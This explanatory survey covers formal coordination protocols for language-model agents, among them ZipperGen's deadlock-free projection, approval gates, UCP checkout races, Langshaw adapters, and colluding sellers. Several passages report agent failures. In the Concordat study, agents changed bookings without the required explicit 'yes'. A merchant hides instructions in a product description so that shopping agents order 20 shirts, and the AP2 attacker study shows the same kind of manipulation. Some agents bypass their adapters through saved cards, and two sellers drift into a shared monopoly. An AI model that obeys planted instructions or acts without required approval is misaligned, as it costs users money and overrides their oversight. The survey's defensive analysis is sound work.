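Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, studied a broader problem called distributed synthesis, in which a computer is given a network of processes and a property and must find a program for each process so that the property holds whatever inputs arrive from outside. Realizability starts from a protocol someone has already written, but here the computer has to invent the protocol too. Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can decide for every network and property whether suitable programs exist. An algorithm exists for hierarchical networks, but its running time can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

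In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (2005), Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that the problem is undecidable exactly when the network contains an information fork, where two processes each receive outside information that the other cannot fully deduce. A and B, with separate users, are the simplest example. If both agents received every request, there would be no fork. Two processes with the same information can simulate each other, so the synthesis algorithm merges them into one. In this theory, a central controller has an advantage because all its decisions draw on the same information, and two peers with that information would have the same advantage.

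Peers can sometimes keep a particular rule even though the general problem is undecidable, as the quota steps do for the spending limit. But no tool can settle every case, so somebody may have to invent a protocol and prove it correct. Pnueli and Rosner also assumed finite-state programs that act in step with one another. *Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2021) considers processes that run at their own pace and exchange their full histories whenever they synchronise. It describes the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases in that setting as a long-standing open question. Later that year, *Distributed Asynchronous Games With Causal Memory are Undecidable* showed that the general problem has no algorithm there either. These methods could be used to design the adapters that check a language-model agent's messages, but not to produce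 the agent itself.

### What a central ledger costs

A ledger can fail to keep the limit if its cost figures are wrong. If it approves 60 for a computing job and the final bill is 75, its total is 15 too low. Zhu and Wang therefore require each purchase to have a maximum charge that the gateway can enforce, and they offer no hard guarantee for services where it can't. *Token Budgets* likewise requires a cautious cost estimate in advance. If a lead agent keeps the total in its own notes, the total is also subject to language model errors, which experiments on centrally led teams have measured.

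Delay depends on where the ledger runs. Bailis and colleagues put the capacity of a single machine at tens to hundreds of thousands of conflicting transactions per second. If copies in Virginia and Oregon have to agree on each transaction, each one takes about 83 milliseconds and the rate falls to 12 per second. With eight sites around the world, the rate is slightly more than 2 per second. These delays would hardly matter for two agents that take several seconds to choose a purchase. But if a thousand agents each sent a request at once to the ledger in Virginia and Oregon, the last would wait about 83 seconds.

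Companies accept the delay that extra copies of the ledger add because a ledger on one machine is a single point of failure. If that machine goes down and the agents have no other way to pay, the limit still holds, but all work that costs money stops. Letting agents pay whenever the ledger doesn't respond would keep the work going, but the limit would no longer be guaranteed.

Copies don't fully solve this problem, because the connection between them can fail. Zhu and Wang proved that if both sides can still spend unallotted money during such a break, they risk spending it twice. Each side can therefore safely spend only what it received beforehand. For example, the ledger could put 30 on a prepaid card for each agent and keep the remaining 40. During an outage, each agent could spend up to 30, and the card issuer would enforce the limit even if an agent falsely claimed more quota. But A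 could not make its purchase of 60 until the ledger was working again, even if B had nothing to buy.

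## ZipperGen, which compiles one workflow into deadlock-free programs for each agent

Enforcing a spending limit takes a ledger or a careful exchange of quota, and no tool can find a suitable protocol in every case. Deadlock is easier to prevent, because a compiler can rule it out before any agent starts. With ZipperGen, an open-source Python framework for teams of language-model agents, a developer writes one workflow for the whole team, and the framework compiles it into a separate program for each agent. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) proved in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* that the resulting programs never deadlock.

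ZipperGen avoids the realizability problem by adding messages that tell the agents which branch to follow. It can therefore accept every well-typed workflow without testing whether separate programs can follow it.

### Message sequence charts

A message sequence chart diagrams one run of a system. Each participant has a vertical line, called its lifeline, which shows its steps from top to bottom. Each message is an arrow from the sender's lifeline to the receiver's. The International Telecommunication Union maintains the notation as a standard. A chart puts two steps in order only if they lie on the same lifeline or a chain of messages leads from one to the other. Otherwise they may happen in either order or at the same time.

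Bollig and colleagues define a chart as one list of steps per participant. Every received message must have a sender, the sender and receiver must agree on the type of data it contains, and following the lifelines and arrows forward must never lead from a step back to itself. Each participant has a separate queue for messages from each of the others, and messages leave a queue in the order they entered it. A workflow stands for a set of charts, one for each way its choices can turn out.

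### The language and its projection

The language has five constructs besides an empty statement. In the table, A and B are participants, and P and Q are smaller workflows.

| Construct | Meaning | What projection produces |
|---|---|---|
| msg A(*x*) → B(*y*) | A sends *x* to B, which stores it as *y* | A send for A and a receive for B |
| act A: *y* = *f*(*x*) | A runs *f* on *x* and stores the result as *y* | The action for A |
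| P; Q | P, then Q | For each participant, its part of P followed by its part of Q |
| if *c*@B then P else Q | B tests condition *c* and chooses P or Q | For B, the test, a message announcing the choice to every other participant in P or Q, and B's part of the chosen branch. Each of the others waits for the announcement and then follows its own part |
| while *c*@B do P exit Q | B tests *c* before each round, repeats P while *c* is true, then goes on to Q | The same, with an announcement before every round and another on leaving the loop |

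The function *f* can be a language-model call, a tool call, ordinary code or a question to a person. The compiler uses only the types of its inputs and outputs, for example that it takes a text and returns a yes or no, so the proof holds however unpredictable the model is. The projected program, not the model, controls when to send messages. It calls the model, stores the answer and moves on to the next step. In the purchase order, an impatient customer could not persuade a language-model invoicer to bill early, because the invoicer's program would not call the model for an invoice until the "date sent" notice had arrived.

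Every "if" and "while" has an owner, written after the @ sign, and only the owner tests the condition. The owner announces its choices in control messages. These carry a tag that ordinary data cannot contain, so no text from a model can be mistaken for a control message.

Projection also takes little computation. ZipperGen derives the programs directly from the structure of the workflow, whereas checking whether an arbitrary protocol is implementable can take exponential time. The programs' combined length grows at most in proportion to the workflow's length times the number of participants.

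### A result that arrives before the critique

One of the paper's examples has four participants: a Planner, a human Reviewer, an Executor and an Orchestrator. Despite its name, the Orchestrator only combines the results at the end and does not direct the others. Each of the last four columns below shows one participant's program, read from top to bottom.

| Part of the workflow | Planner | Reviewer | Executor | Orchestrator |
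|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Writes a plan and decides whether it needs review | | | |
| Choice | Announces the choice to the Reviewer and the Orchestrator | Waits for the choice | | Waits for the choice |
| If the plan needs review | Sends the plan to the Reviewer | Receives the plan, writes a critique and sends it to the Orchestrator | | Waits for the critique |
| If it does not | Records that there was no review | | | |
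| Execution | Sends the plan to the Executor | | Receives the plan, carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator | Waits for the result |
| Summary | | | | Writes a summary from the critique and the result |

If the plan needs review, the Planner sends it to the Reviewer and then immediately to the Executor. The Reviewer and the Executor then work at the same time, so a fast Executor may deliver its result before the Reviewer has opened the plan.

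Without control messages, the Orchestrator might handle messages as they arrived. With a result but no critique, it couldn't determine whether a critique was coming or the Planner had skipped the review. If it went ahead, it would write its summary with the critique at its initial value, "no review", while a person was still reviewing the plan.

With projection, the Orchestrator's program first waits for the Planner's choice. If the choice is "review", the program takes the critique from the Reviewer's queue before it checks the Executor's queue, where any early result stays until then. If the choice is "no review", it checks the Executor's queue directly. The Executor needs no control message because its steps are the same either way.

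### Counting control messages in a loop

In a second example, A tosses a coin again and again, and B performs one step for each toss:

while *heads*@A do { A: *heads* = toss(); B: *b* = step() } exit { }

Suppose *heads* is true when the loop starts, and the tosses inside it give three heads and then a tail. A sends "continue" before each of the four tosses and "exit" after the tail, which makes five control messages, and B performs four steps. If the first head instead comes from a toss before the loop, only three tosses happen inside it, so A sends four control messages and B performs three steps. In general, a loop with *n* rounds and *r* participants besides the owner needs *r*(*n* + 1) control messages.

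A and B exchange no other messages, so B has no other way to learn how many steps to perform. A could send B the total after the last toss, but then B could not start until A had finished.

### The theorem and its conditions

In a well-typed workflow, the sender and receiver of each message agree on its type, each action's result fits the variables that store it, and each condition uses only data that its owner holds. The main theorem is that every such workflow has the same finished runs as its projected programs, apart from the control messages. A corollary is that the programs cannot deadlock, because they can still go on to a finished run from any point they can reach.

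Informally, the programs cannot deadlock because some participant can always proceed until the workflow is finished. Control messages keep all the participants on the same branches, so the workflow's text gives their steps a common order. If a run has stopped partway, the participant responsible for the earliest untaken step has finished all its own earlier steps. If the step is an action, the participant can perform it. If it is a send, the queue has room. If it is a receive, the message is already in the queue, because the send comes earlier in the text.

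The proof has to handle participants that are in different parts of the workflow, as when the Executor starts work while the Reviewer is still in the review branch. Bollig and colleagues prove a "Zipper lemma", which shows that participants that are behind can always finish the earlier part in a way that fits what the others have already done. They checked all their results in Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean proof covers the formal language but not the Python implementation, where a bug could still cause a deadlock.

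The theorem covers runs that end, so it assumes that every loop stops and every action returns. If a model call never returns, every agent that needs its answer waits forever. Bollig and colleagues leave time-outs to future work. They also assume that queues have unlimited room and lose no messages. The corollary guarantees that a finished run always remains possible, but not that every agent will get a turn to run.

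ZipperGen has a further limit that would affect the seller in the purchase order. A semicolon orders each participant's own steps, but not the steps of different participants. If a workflow reads "the shipper sends the date to the scheduler; the invoicer sends the invoice to the customer", the invoice may still go out before the date. ZipperGen accepts this workflow and treats a run with the early invoice as correct. To prevent it, the developer still has to add the "date sent" notice to the workflow.

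### Session types and choreographic programming

ZipperGen draws on two older lines of research. Multiparty session types begin with a global type, which describes the messages that a protocol allows. Projection turns it into a local type for each participant, and a type checker checks each participant's program against its local type. In choreographic programming, the global text is a complete program that includes the computations, and a compiler generates each participant's program from it. ZipperGen takes this second approach. Standard projections for session types reject some protocols in which a participant would have to act differently in two branches without learning which one applies. ZipperGen avoids this problem by using control messages.

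Published proofs in this field have contained errors, which is a good reason to check them by computer. *What is a Good Projection?* (Masters and Yoshida, 2026) proves eight published projections correct and four incorrect. With the incorrect ones, programs can pass the type checker and still go wrong. For *Mech* (2026), Qin, Peressotti and Montesi wrote over 40,000 lines of Lean about choreographic programming. They found that the rules in Montesi's own textbook allowed deadlocks when a choice depends on whose message arrives first, and replaced them. ZipperGen avoids this problem by giving every choice a single owner. *Mechanizing Choreographic Programs and Hoare Logic with State Transformers* (Böhler, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) gives another Lean proof of deadlock freedom, for a language in which the owner announces each choice to all participants, including those with no part in what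 follows.

ZipperGen's theory assumes a fixed set of participants, but language-model agents often create sub-agents as they work. *Step in Tine* (Samuelson, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a choreographic language in which programs can start new processes without risking deadlock. The existing processes must learn the new one's name and must not wait for it after it has ended, and the new process needs code that matches what the others expect of it. To ensure this, the language ties each new process to a definite stretch of the program text. The compiler derives the process's code from that stretch and rejects any program that might need the process outside it. These results, also checked in Lean, apply to processes that the program itself starts. If a language model launches a sub-agent on its own, say by running a command, the compiler has no text from which to derive that sub-agent's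 part.

### Two models agree on a diagnosis

In the paper's longest example, two language models judge whether a diagnosis such as sepsis fits a patient's notes. Each model first reaches a verdict alone. The second model's program sends its verdict to the first model's program, which compares the two. If they differ, the programs exchange verdicts and reasons, both models reconsider, and the first program compares the new verdicts. This repeats until the models agree or reach a round limit. The first program controls the loop and sends the second control messages that indicate whether another round will follow. The user receives the shared verdict, or "unknown" if there is none.

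Projection guarantees that the two programs never deadlock. The first verdicts are independent in that neither model has received the other's reasoning, because the workflow has no message between them before that point. The limit on rounds depends on a counter in ordinary code, which must start at zero and go up by one each round.

None of this guarantees that the diagnosis is correct. Two models with similar training may make the same mistake, and the workflow then stops at once because they agree. Bollig and colleagues present the example as an illustration and report no accuracy results.

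### Workflows that a model writes during a run

A developer can also leave part of a workflow for a language model to write once the task is known. The model receives a description of the task, the input data, the names of the available workers and a list of actions it may use. ZipperGen checks the types and data flow of the model's workflow, then projects and runs it. By default the model may only arrange the listed actions in sequence, but the developer can also allow branches, loops or new actions.

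The generated workflow cannot read the main workflow's variables, and it returns only a declared result. It has the same guarantee against deadlock as a handwritten workflow. But it can send an email if the listed actions include sending one.

Bollig and colleagues tested this with the expression (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − *x*), which a model had to divide among three calculator agents. When *x* is 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the whole expression as 0 in that case. Six older models each had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run to write a valid workflow. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never produced one. The other three produced 28 valid workflows, all of which ran to the end, but six gave −10 instead of 0 because they replaced only the division with 0. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow at the first attempt in every run, but only six of the ten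 were correct. GPT-4.1 mini always needed more than one attempt and got nine right.

Newer models make fewer such mistakes. In a later test, described below with the extension it used, GPT-6 Astra wrote two kinds of workflow three times each, and all six final versions were correct. In one run, the model at first attached a condition to the wrong agent's history. ZipperGen's validation missed this error, but tests the model had written caught it.

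In a system from Rutgers University's Sensing & Reasoning Lab, a language model writes a protocol that may be faulty. A model checker searches the protocol's possible runs for failures, and each failure guides a repair. The verified steps then go into the agents' prompts, and a monitor supervises the agents as they run. In ZipperGen, the steps are a program that calls the language model, so their order does not depend on the model following a prompt.

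### Approval before action

Take the rule "the tool call happens only after human approval". In ZipperGen, a developer can give the choice to the human and put the tool call inside the approved branch:

Human: *approved* = approve(*plan*); if *approved*@Human then { Executor: run_tool(*plan*) } else { }

If the Executor already has the plan, projection puts four events in a fixed order: the person answers, the person's program sends the choice, the Executor's program receives it, and the Executor's program calls the tool. Network delays cannot change this order. The Executor's program enforces the safety property that the tool never runs before approval. The main assumption is that nothing else can call the tool.

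The review workflow lacks this protection, although the paper calls it "reviewed_execution". The Reviewer sends its critique to the Orchestrator, and the Executor doesn't wait for it. If the plan deletes the wrong folder, the folder may be gone before the Reviewer objects. The Planner's model also determines whether its own plan needs review, so if the model is mistaken or manipulated, the plan can skip the Reviewer.

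A short example on ZipperGen's website, *Global workflows for LLM agents*, has a similar gap. An Editor approves or rejects a draft tweet. If the Editor rejects it, the Writer revises it and sends the new version to the user without a second approval. Projection preserves this order, so developers need to check for themselves that the workflow expresses the rule they want.

An approval can be mistaken even when it comes at the right point in the workflow. The person may misread the plan, or approve it because a model's summary was misleading. The approval may also refer to something that has since changed. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, describes a software patch that changes after it has passed its tests. The merge still follows a successful test, as the workflow requires, but nobody has tested the merged version.

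Bollig therefore extended ZipperGen so that the agent that owns a choice can check what it has learned about other agents. For example, the agent that merges patches can require that the latest test result it knows of is for the current version, and that it knows of no later failure. GPT-6 Astra used this extension. The check doesn't cover messages that have yet to arrive, so if the testing agent has just found a failure and its message is still on the way, the merge goes ahead.

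What counts as approval can be unclear too. *Concordat* tested an airline's rule that an agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Simulated customers replied to the first request for confirmation with "just do it and stop asking". Agents that had the rule only in their instructions made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. When software withheld the booking tools until the customer's latest message contained a "yes", agents made no such changes, and task success did not differ significantly. But the software and the researcher's count used the same keyword test, which would also accept "yes, but not that one". A confirmation button for each change would be safer.

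### What happens outside the projected program

The types in a workflow put few limits on content. ZipperGen delivers messages in the correct order, but a critique, which has to be text, can still be false, and a plan of the right type can still be harmful.

Projection also doesn't control what happens inside an action. If "carry out the plan" starts an agent with a web browser and a payment card, the workflow covers only the action's start and result. In between, the agent could buy something, write to a stranger or contact another agent in the team through a shared file. Preventing this requires limits on the action itself, such as a sandbox or a payment ledger that holds the only credentials.

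The guarantee also requires every participant to run its projected program. ZipperGen runs them all as threads of one program under one operator's control. If the Executor belonged to another company, that company could replace the Executor's program with one that calls the tool without waiting for approval. The Human's program would still send its choice at the right moment but could not stop the call.

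## Shopping agents with different owners and the Universal Commerce Protocol

ZipperGen's guarantee depends on one operator running every participant's program. When an agent shops for someone, no single operator runs the programs of the agent, merchant, digital wallet and payment provider. All four may have different owners, and none is entitled to direct the others, so they need a shared protocol.

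The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for such purchases. Google launched it in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as co-developers, according to PPC Land. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) presents it as a common language for shopping apps, merchants and payment providers. Merchants can connect to it in several ways, including through A2A.

Under UCP, the shopper's agent gets a payment token from the wallet and passes it to the merchant, who redeems it with the payment provider. The agent and the merchant each publish a profile of the features they support. UCP (2026) lets the merchant choose the protocol version and features from those both support.

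### From cart to order

A checkout has five operations, and the shopper's agent starts all of them. "Create" opens a session with a list of items, "update" changes it, "get" retrieves its current state, "complete" places the order, and "cancel" abandons it. The merchant replies to each request with the current session, including recalculated prices.

In an example from UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026), an agent creates a session for two red T-shirts at $25 each, which come to $54 with tax. The merchant marks the session "incomplete" because the buyer's email address is missing. The agent sends the email in an update, and the merchant asks for a delivery address. The agent sends that in another update, and the merchant offers standard or express delivery. Once the agent has chosen, the merchant marks the session "ready for complete", and the agent sends "complete" with the payment token.

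### An update that arrives too late

Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) found in *Strabo* that UCP assumes, without stating it, that an agent waits for the reply to each request before sending the next one about the same session. An agent that doesn't wait can place the wrong order, for example when a session holds one T-shirt for $27 with tax and is ready to complete, but the shopper now wants two.

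1. The agent sends an update that changes the quantity from one to two.
2. Without waiting for a reply, it sends "complete".
3. The network delays the update, so "complete" reaches the merchant first.
4. The merchant's session still holds one T-shirt, so the merchant places an order for one and charges $27.
5. The update arrives after the merchant has placed the order.

Both messages are valid, and the agent sent them in the right order. If the shopper had instead reduced the order from two T-shirts to one, the same delay would have cost an extra $27. ZipperGen rules this out by assuming that messages from one participant to another stay in order, but separate web requests can arrive out of order.

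The merchant cannot detect the mistake. In UCP's example, "complete" contains payment details and data for fraud checks, but neither the items nor the total. The agent's programmer can prevent the race by making the agent wait, but the merchant cannot check that a stranger's agent waits.

Retries carry a similar risk. UCP requires each request to include an idempotency key, a code that lets the merchant recognise a repeated request and avoid placing a second order. Google's sample agent makes a new random key for every request, so the merchant can recognise a request resent by the network software, but not a retry by the agent itself.

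### The checkout as a Langshaw protocol

Christie and colleagues rewrote the checkout in Langshaw, a protocol language that Singh, Christie and Chopra introduced in *Langshaw* (2026). A Langshaw protocol lists the actions each role may take and the information each action needs, and the order of messages follows from these needs. The simpler of the two rewritten checkouts, SimpleUCP, has six actions.

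| Action | Who takes it | What it adds | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Shopper's agent | Items, currency, buyer, discount codes, delivery and payment preferences | Nothing |
| Created | Merchant | Session number, totals, payment options, discounts and delivery details | Create |
| Failed | Merchant | Reason | Create |
| Complete | Shopper's agent | Payment data and data for fraud checks | Created |
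| Completed | Merchant | Order details | Complete |
| Cancel | Shopper's agent | Nothing | Created |

Every action includes a key, here a checkout number that the shopper's agent chooses. All actions with the same key belong to the same checkout, and each value can be set only once per checkout. A merchant that has put a total of $27 in "Created" cannot change it to $30 later in the same checkout.

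A "sayso" rule specifies who may set each value. The shopper's agent sets the items and the merchant sets the totals. If several roles may set the same value, the rule ranks them. A "nono" rule makes two actions mutually exclusive, such as Completed and Failed. A "nogo" rule works in one direction only. If "cancel" has a nogo against "complete", an agent cannot complete a cancelled checkout, but it can still try to cancel a completed one.

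SimpleUCP prevents the T-shirt race by having no update action. To buy two T-shirts instead of one, the agent cancels checkout 1 and creates checkout 2 with a quantity of two. It can't complete checkout 2 until the merchant has replied with "Created", because "Complete" must contain the merchant's session number. An order under checkout 2 is therefore always for two T-shirts. But an observer cannot tell whether a cancellation means the shopper has changed the order or given up on it.

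The second version keeps updates and gives each one a version number as an additional key. Christie and colleagues point out that this number does not by itself put the updates in order. "Complete" requires the merchant's reply to "create" but not the reply to the latest update, so it can still arrive before an update sent earlier. The developer has to choose version numbers that can be sorted and write code that acts on the latest version.

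### Checking for conflicts before anything runs

Mutual exclusion between two actions is easy to keep if the same role takes both, as in SimpleUCP, where Completed and Failed are both the merchant's actions. If different roles take them, each party may act before it learns what the other has done.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a purchase that involves a buyer, a seller and a shipper. The buyer may reject the quote or the shipper may deliver the goods, but the protocol forbids both in the same purchase. The shipper can deliver only if it has an address, which the buyer provides by accepting the quote. A buyer who has accepted cannot also reject, so rejection and delivery never occur together.

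Without the rule against both accepting and rejecting, the buyer could accept, wait until the seller had instructed the shipper, and then reject the quote while the shipper was delivering. The protocol would still forbid "reject" together with "deliver", but neither party could ensure on its own that this rule was followed. Singh and colleagues wrote a program that finds such conflicts by exploring the possible runs. It also checks liveness, meaning that every purchase reaches an agreed end. The liveness check for this protocol took about half a second on a laptop.

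### Adapters that offer only legal actions

An agent must still follow the protocol while it runs. *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) gives each agent an adapter to help with this. Before acting, the agent requests a list of currently legal actions from the adapter, which fills in any values that are already set. The agent chooses an action and supplies the missing values, and the adapter checks the result before attempting it.

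In SimpleUCP, an agent that has just sent "create" would not find "complete" on its list of legal actions. Even a language model that would otherwise skip ahead cannot send "complete" through the adapter until the merchant has replied. Unlike a ZipperGen program, a Peach adapter lets the agent choose among the legal actions, which suits owners who want their agents to negotiate in their own way.

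Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, proved a compliance theorem for an earlier adapter of the same kind. Kiko uses BSPL, a lower-level protocol language into which Langshaw protocols can be compiled. Under the theorem, a group of Kiko agents can reach only situations that the protocol permits, whatever the agents decide. If an agent tries to send both "buy" and "reject" for the same quote, its adapter sends neither. Christie and colleagues also proved that if every message arrives, suitably written agents can produce any run that the protocol allows, so the adapters are not needlessly strict.

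The compliance theorem holds even if the network reorders or loses messages, but it requires every agent to send its messages through an adapter. It covers only the rules in the protocol.

### A test with Google's sample merchant

Christie and colleagues connected a Peach shopping agent to the sample merchant server that Google publishes for UCP. A proxy between them translated Langshaw actions into UCP requests. For "Create", it sent UCP's "create" request, waited for the session number, and sent an update with details that the first request could not contain. The agent completed checkouts. It had 97 lines of code and the proxy had 163, compared with 915 for Google's sample agent. Much of the difference comes from the adapter, which handles the ordering and session tracking and is not in the count.

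The test shows that a shopping agent can adopt a formal protocol without changes to the merchant's software. The researchers call it a demonstration of feasibility, not an exhaustive evaluation of conformance. It covered only the shopper's agent and the merchant, not the wallet or the payment provider. It also doesn't show that language models shop safely with an adapter, because the agent's decisions were written in ordinary code. Google's server continues to accept ordinary UCP requests, so another agent that connects to it directly can still lose the T-shirt race.

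### A shared server returns

In the test, the shopper's agent and the merchant's proxy both used a central server that recorded their actions. The server doesn't decide who acts next, so it is not an orchestrator, but it determines how conflicting actions are handled. In SimpleUCP, an agent may send "complete" and "cancel" for the same checkout at nearly the same time. If the server processes each action immediately, the first to arrive takes effect, but if it processes actions in batches, it may accept both and leave the merchant to choose.

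This setting can determine a price. In the protocol with a shipper, both the buyer and the seller may set the price, but the seller has priority. Suppose the buyer tries to accept at a price of 10 just as the seller is about to quote 20. The table applies the rules from the Peach paper to this case.

| How the adapters are connected | What happens |
|---|---|
| Shared server, actions in batches | If both actions fall in the same batch, the seller's 20 stands and the buyer's acceptance fails |
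| Shared server, each action at once | The first to arrive sets the price, so the buyer may get 10 |
| No shared server | The buyer's adapter asks the seller's for permission to set the price. If the seller has already quoted 20, the request fails. If not, the seller can approve it and give up its right to set the price |

The seller's priority has no effect when the server handles each action as soon as it arrives, because the two actions never compete. Anyone who configures the server can therefore change the outcome without changing the protocol. The operator can also choose whether agents see one another's pending actions. Chopra and colleagues note that showing them could give a tenant a fair chance to buy a house before anyone else, but could also let a trader exploit advance knowledge of other people's orders.

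The version without a server needs no trusted operator, because each adapter keeps its own record and exchanges permissions with the others. Singh and colleagues argue that every run of a compiled protocol corresponds to one that the shared-record version allows, so removing the server introduces no new kinds of run. But the serverless version takes extra messages, and a buyer who needs the seller's permission may wait indefinitely if the seller doesn't respond. Christie and colleagues' UCP study left this version for future work.

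SimpleUCP has less need for a server to settle such contests because only one party may set each value. Ordinary UCP already keeps a central record of each checkout on the merchant's system. Amazon, whose Alexa+ assistant uses UCP's formats, calls the merchant's system the "authoritative source of truth" for the cart, prices, tax and stock. The agent can choose another shop, but each merchant controls the record of its own checkouts.

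The shopping platform has a different kind of power because it can choose which merchants take part. *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026) reports that merchants in the United States can use Google's UCP checkout features once Google selects them. An open protocol may let any two parties communicate, but it doesn't require a platform to do business with every merchant.

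### Strangers without an adapter

Nobody can force a stranger's agent to run an adapter, so a merchant can only decide which requests its own system will accept. Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, a service that lets agents use UCP checkouts, requires every request to be authenticated or signed. This helps a merchant identify the sender and block it after abuse, but it doesn't show what software the sender runs or whether its agent waited for the last reply.

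The merchant can also run its own adapter to check incoming messages. A Kiko adapter discards a message that contradicts its records, such as a quote for a hat when the buyer asked for a ball. It doesn't reject a message just because an earlier one is missing, since the network may deliver messages out of order.

This leaves a gap when the missing message is one that other parties should have exchanged. In one of Kiko's examples, a buyer asks a bank to transfer money, and the bank tells the seller about the payment. Suppose the bank's agent has no adapter and reports a payment that the buyer never requested. The report contradicts nothing in the seller's records, so the seller's adapter accepts it and allows the seller to deliver. The seller would need to check that the money had arrived.

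No adapter can make an agent send a message that is due. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes a seller that has shipped goods and cannot tell whether the payment is late or was never sent. The software lets the seller send one reminder a day for up to five days, but the buyer can ignore them all.

A shopper's own agent may also be able to bypass its adapter, for example by buying through the merchant's website with a saved card. As with the spending ledger, the remedy is to deny the agent access to the card details. They are kept instead in a wallet that pays only for checkouts the adapter has approved.

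### Valid messages with false or manipulative content

Suppose a shopper wants two T-shirts, but the merchant has hidden an instruction in the product description that tells shopping agents to order 20. If the agent obeys, it creates a valid checkout for $540. The agent is allowed to set the quantity, so its adapter accepts 20 just as it would accept two. An inflated price would also be valid, because the merchant is allowed to set the total. The protocol can stop either party from changing its figure later, but it has no record of what the shopper wanted.

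Signatures do not solve this problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which works with UCP, uses signed records called mandates to show what a shopper's agent was authorised to buy. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) discusses a study by Debi and colleagues, who examined AP2 from an attacker's point of view and found that hidden instructions can manipulate an agent before it signs, while the signatures and payment steps still work correctly. If an agent were manipulated into ordering 20 T-shirts, the valid signature would make it harder for the shopper to dispute the charge.

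A message can also be false without manipulating the agent. A merchant may describe a polyester shirt as cotton. The shopper's adapter cannot physically inspect the shirt, and neither AP2 nor the rival Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe specifies a check that the delivered product matches its description.

Some of these harms can be blocked elsewhere. A wallet with a limit of $100 per order would block a $540 payment, whatever led the agent to place the order, but it would still allow a $27 payment for the wrong shirt. Asking the shopper to approve each order could prevent that, but only if the approval screen takes the item and price from the merchant's final reply rather than the agent's summary.

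## Agents that obey the protocol and still cause harm

A purchase can also go badly when nobody lies and no message arrives late. In a short protocol for buying a book, the buyer sends a title, the seller replies with a price, and the buyer announces whether the price is within budget. If it is, they exchange the book for the money. Projection gives each party a program that cannot deadlock. But if the seller asks 90 for a battered copy worth 10 and the buyer's budget is 100, the buyer's program pays. The protocol specifies who sends what and when, but it gives neither party a reason to deal fairly or to take part.

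Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, start from this example to introduce a choreographic language for agents that pursue their own interests.

### Turning a protocol into a game

Pact adds explicit choices, declared values and unknown facts about the world. In the original protocol, a fixed function sets the seller's price, and the buyer accepts anything under its budget. The Pact version specifies only that the seller chooses a number and that the buyer then chooses yes or no.

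A declaration of values lists what matters to an agent. Everyone is assumed to value money, and the buyer also declares that it values the quality of the book. It doesn't declare how much, because revealing the most it would pay would weaken its bargaining position. Other agents can use the declaration to propose protocols that the buyer has a reason to accept. If the buyer declares nothing, they may propose protocols in which it pays but gets nothing in return.

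Pact treats the world as a third participant that makes its own choices, including whether the book is a good copy. Each agent supplies its own estimate of how likely a good copy is.

With these additions, the protocol describes a game in the sense of game theory. It specifies the players, the moves open to each, what each player knows when it moves, and what the outcomes are worth to them. The order of messages determines what each player knows. When the buyer decides, for example, it has received the price but has not seen the book. An agent can analyse the game before joining to work out whether it expects to gain.

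### A buyer who judges quality by price

Gopinathan and colleagues wrote a solver that computes how each party should act, given its beliefs about the other. The buyer's model contains a simulated seller, which contains a simpler simulated buyer, and so on down to a chosen depth. At depth zero, the buyer takes a high price as a strong sign of quality and becomes more likely to accept as the price rises. A seller that anticipates this asks a high price whatever the quality. A buyer that reasons more deeply trusts the price less, and its chance of accepting varies less with the price.

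This reproduces part of the "market for lemons" that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose half of all second-hand copies are worth 20 to a buyer and half are worth 4. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, 12. If the owners of good copies want at least 15, they stop selling, and only bad copies remain. The Pact solver shows the buyer's loss of trust but not the withdrawal of good copies, because its seller maximises revenue and loses no more by selling a good copy than a bad one.

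Gopinathan and colleagues, who prepared the paper for a workshop in June 2026, call the work preliminary. They have a Python implementation, but they have not yet formally defined the language's meaning or proved that its translation into games is correct. They still plan to build tools that find equilibria or check whether a protocol rewards honest behaviour. Pact only analyses incentives, so if the solver finds that the seller gains by overcharging, somebody still has to change the protocol, or the buyer has to walk away.

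Walking away protects only the parties to a protocol. Two sellers may both be happy with an arrangement whose cost falls on their customers.

### Two sellers divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) takes as its model a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two sellers both make products A and B. Seller 1 makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while seller 2 makes A for 50 and B for 40. In each round, each seller chooses how much of each product to put on sale, up to 100 units in total. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity of it on sale. The sellers cannot write to each other, but both see past quantities and prices.

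If each seller maximises its own profit for the round, taking the other's quantities as given, the market settles at the first row of the table. This is the Nash equilibrium, the competitive benchmark here. The later rows show one way the sellers can move away from it.

| Step | Price of A | Price of B | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes 46.7 of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other | 63.3 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 1,444 |
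| Seller 1 stops making B | 63.3 | 76.7 | 1,089 | 2,067 |
| Seller 2 stops making A | 76.7 | 76.7 | 1,711 | 1,711 |
| Each raises output of its remaining product to 60 | 70 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Every message in the table is a valid pair of quantities, and a firm may drop a product for ordinary reasons, so an adapter that checks messages one at a time has no grounds to reject any of them. Yet by the last step, each seller has a monopoly. Customers get 60 units of each product instead of 73.3 and pay 70 per unit instead of 63.3, while each seller earns about 356 more per round.

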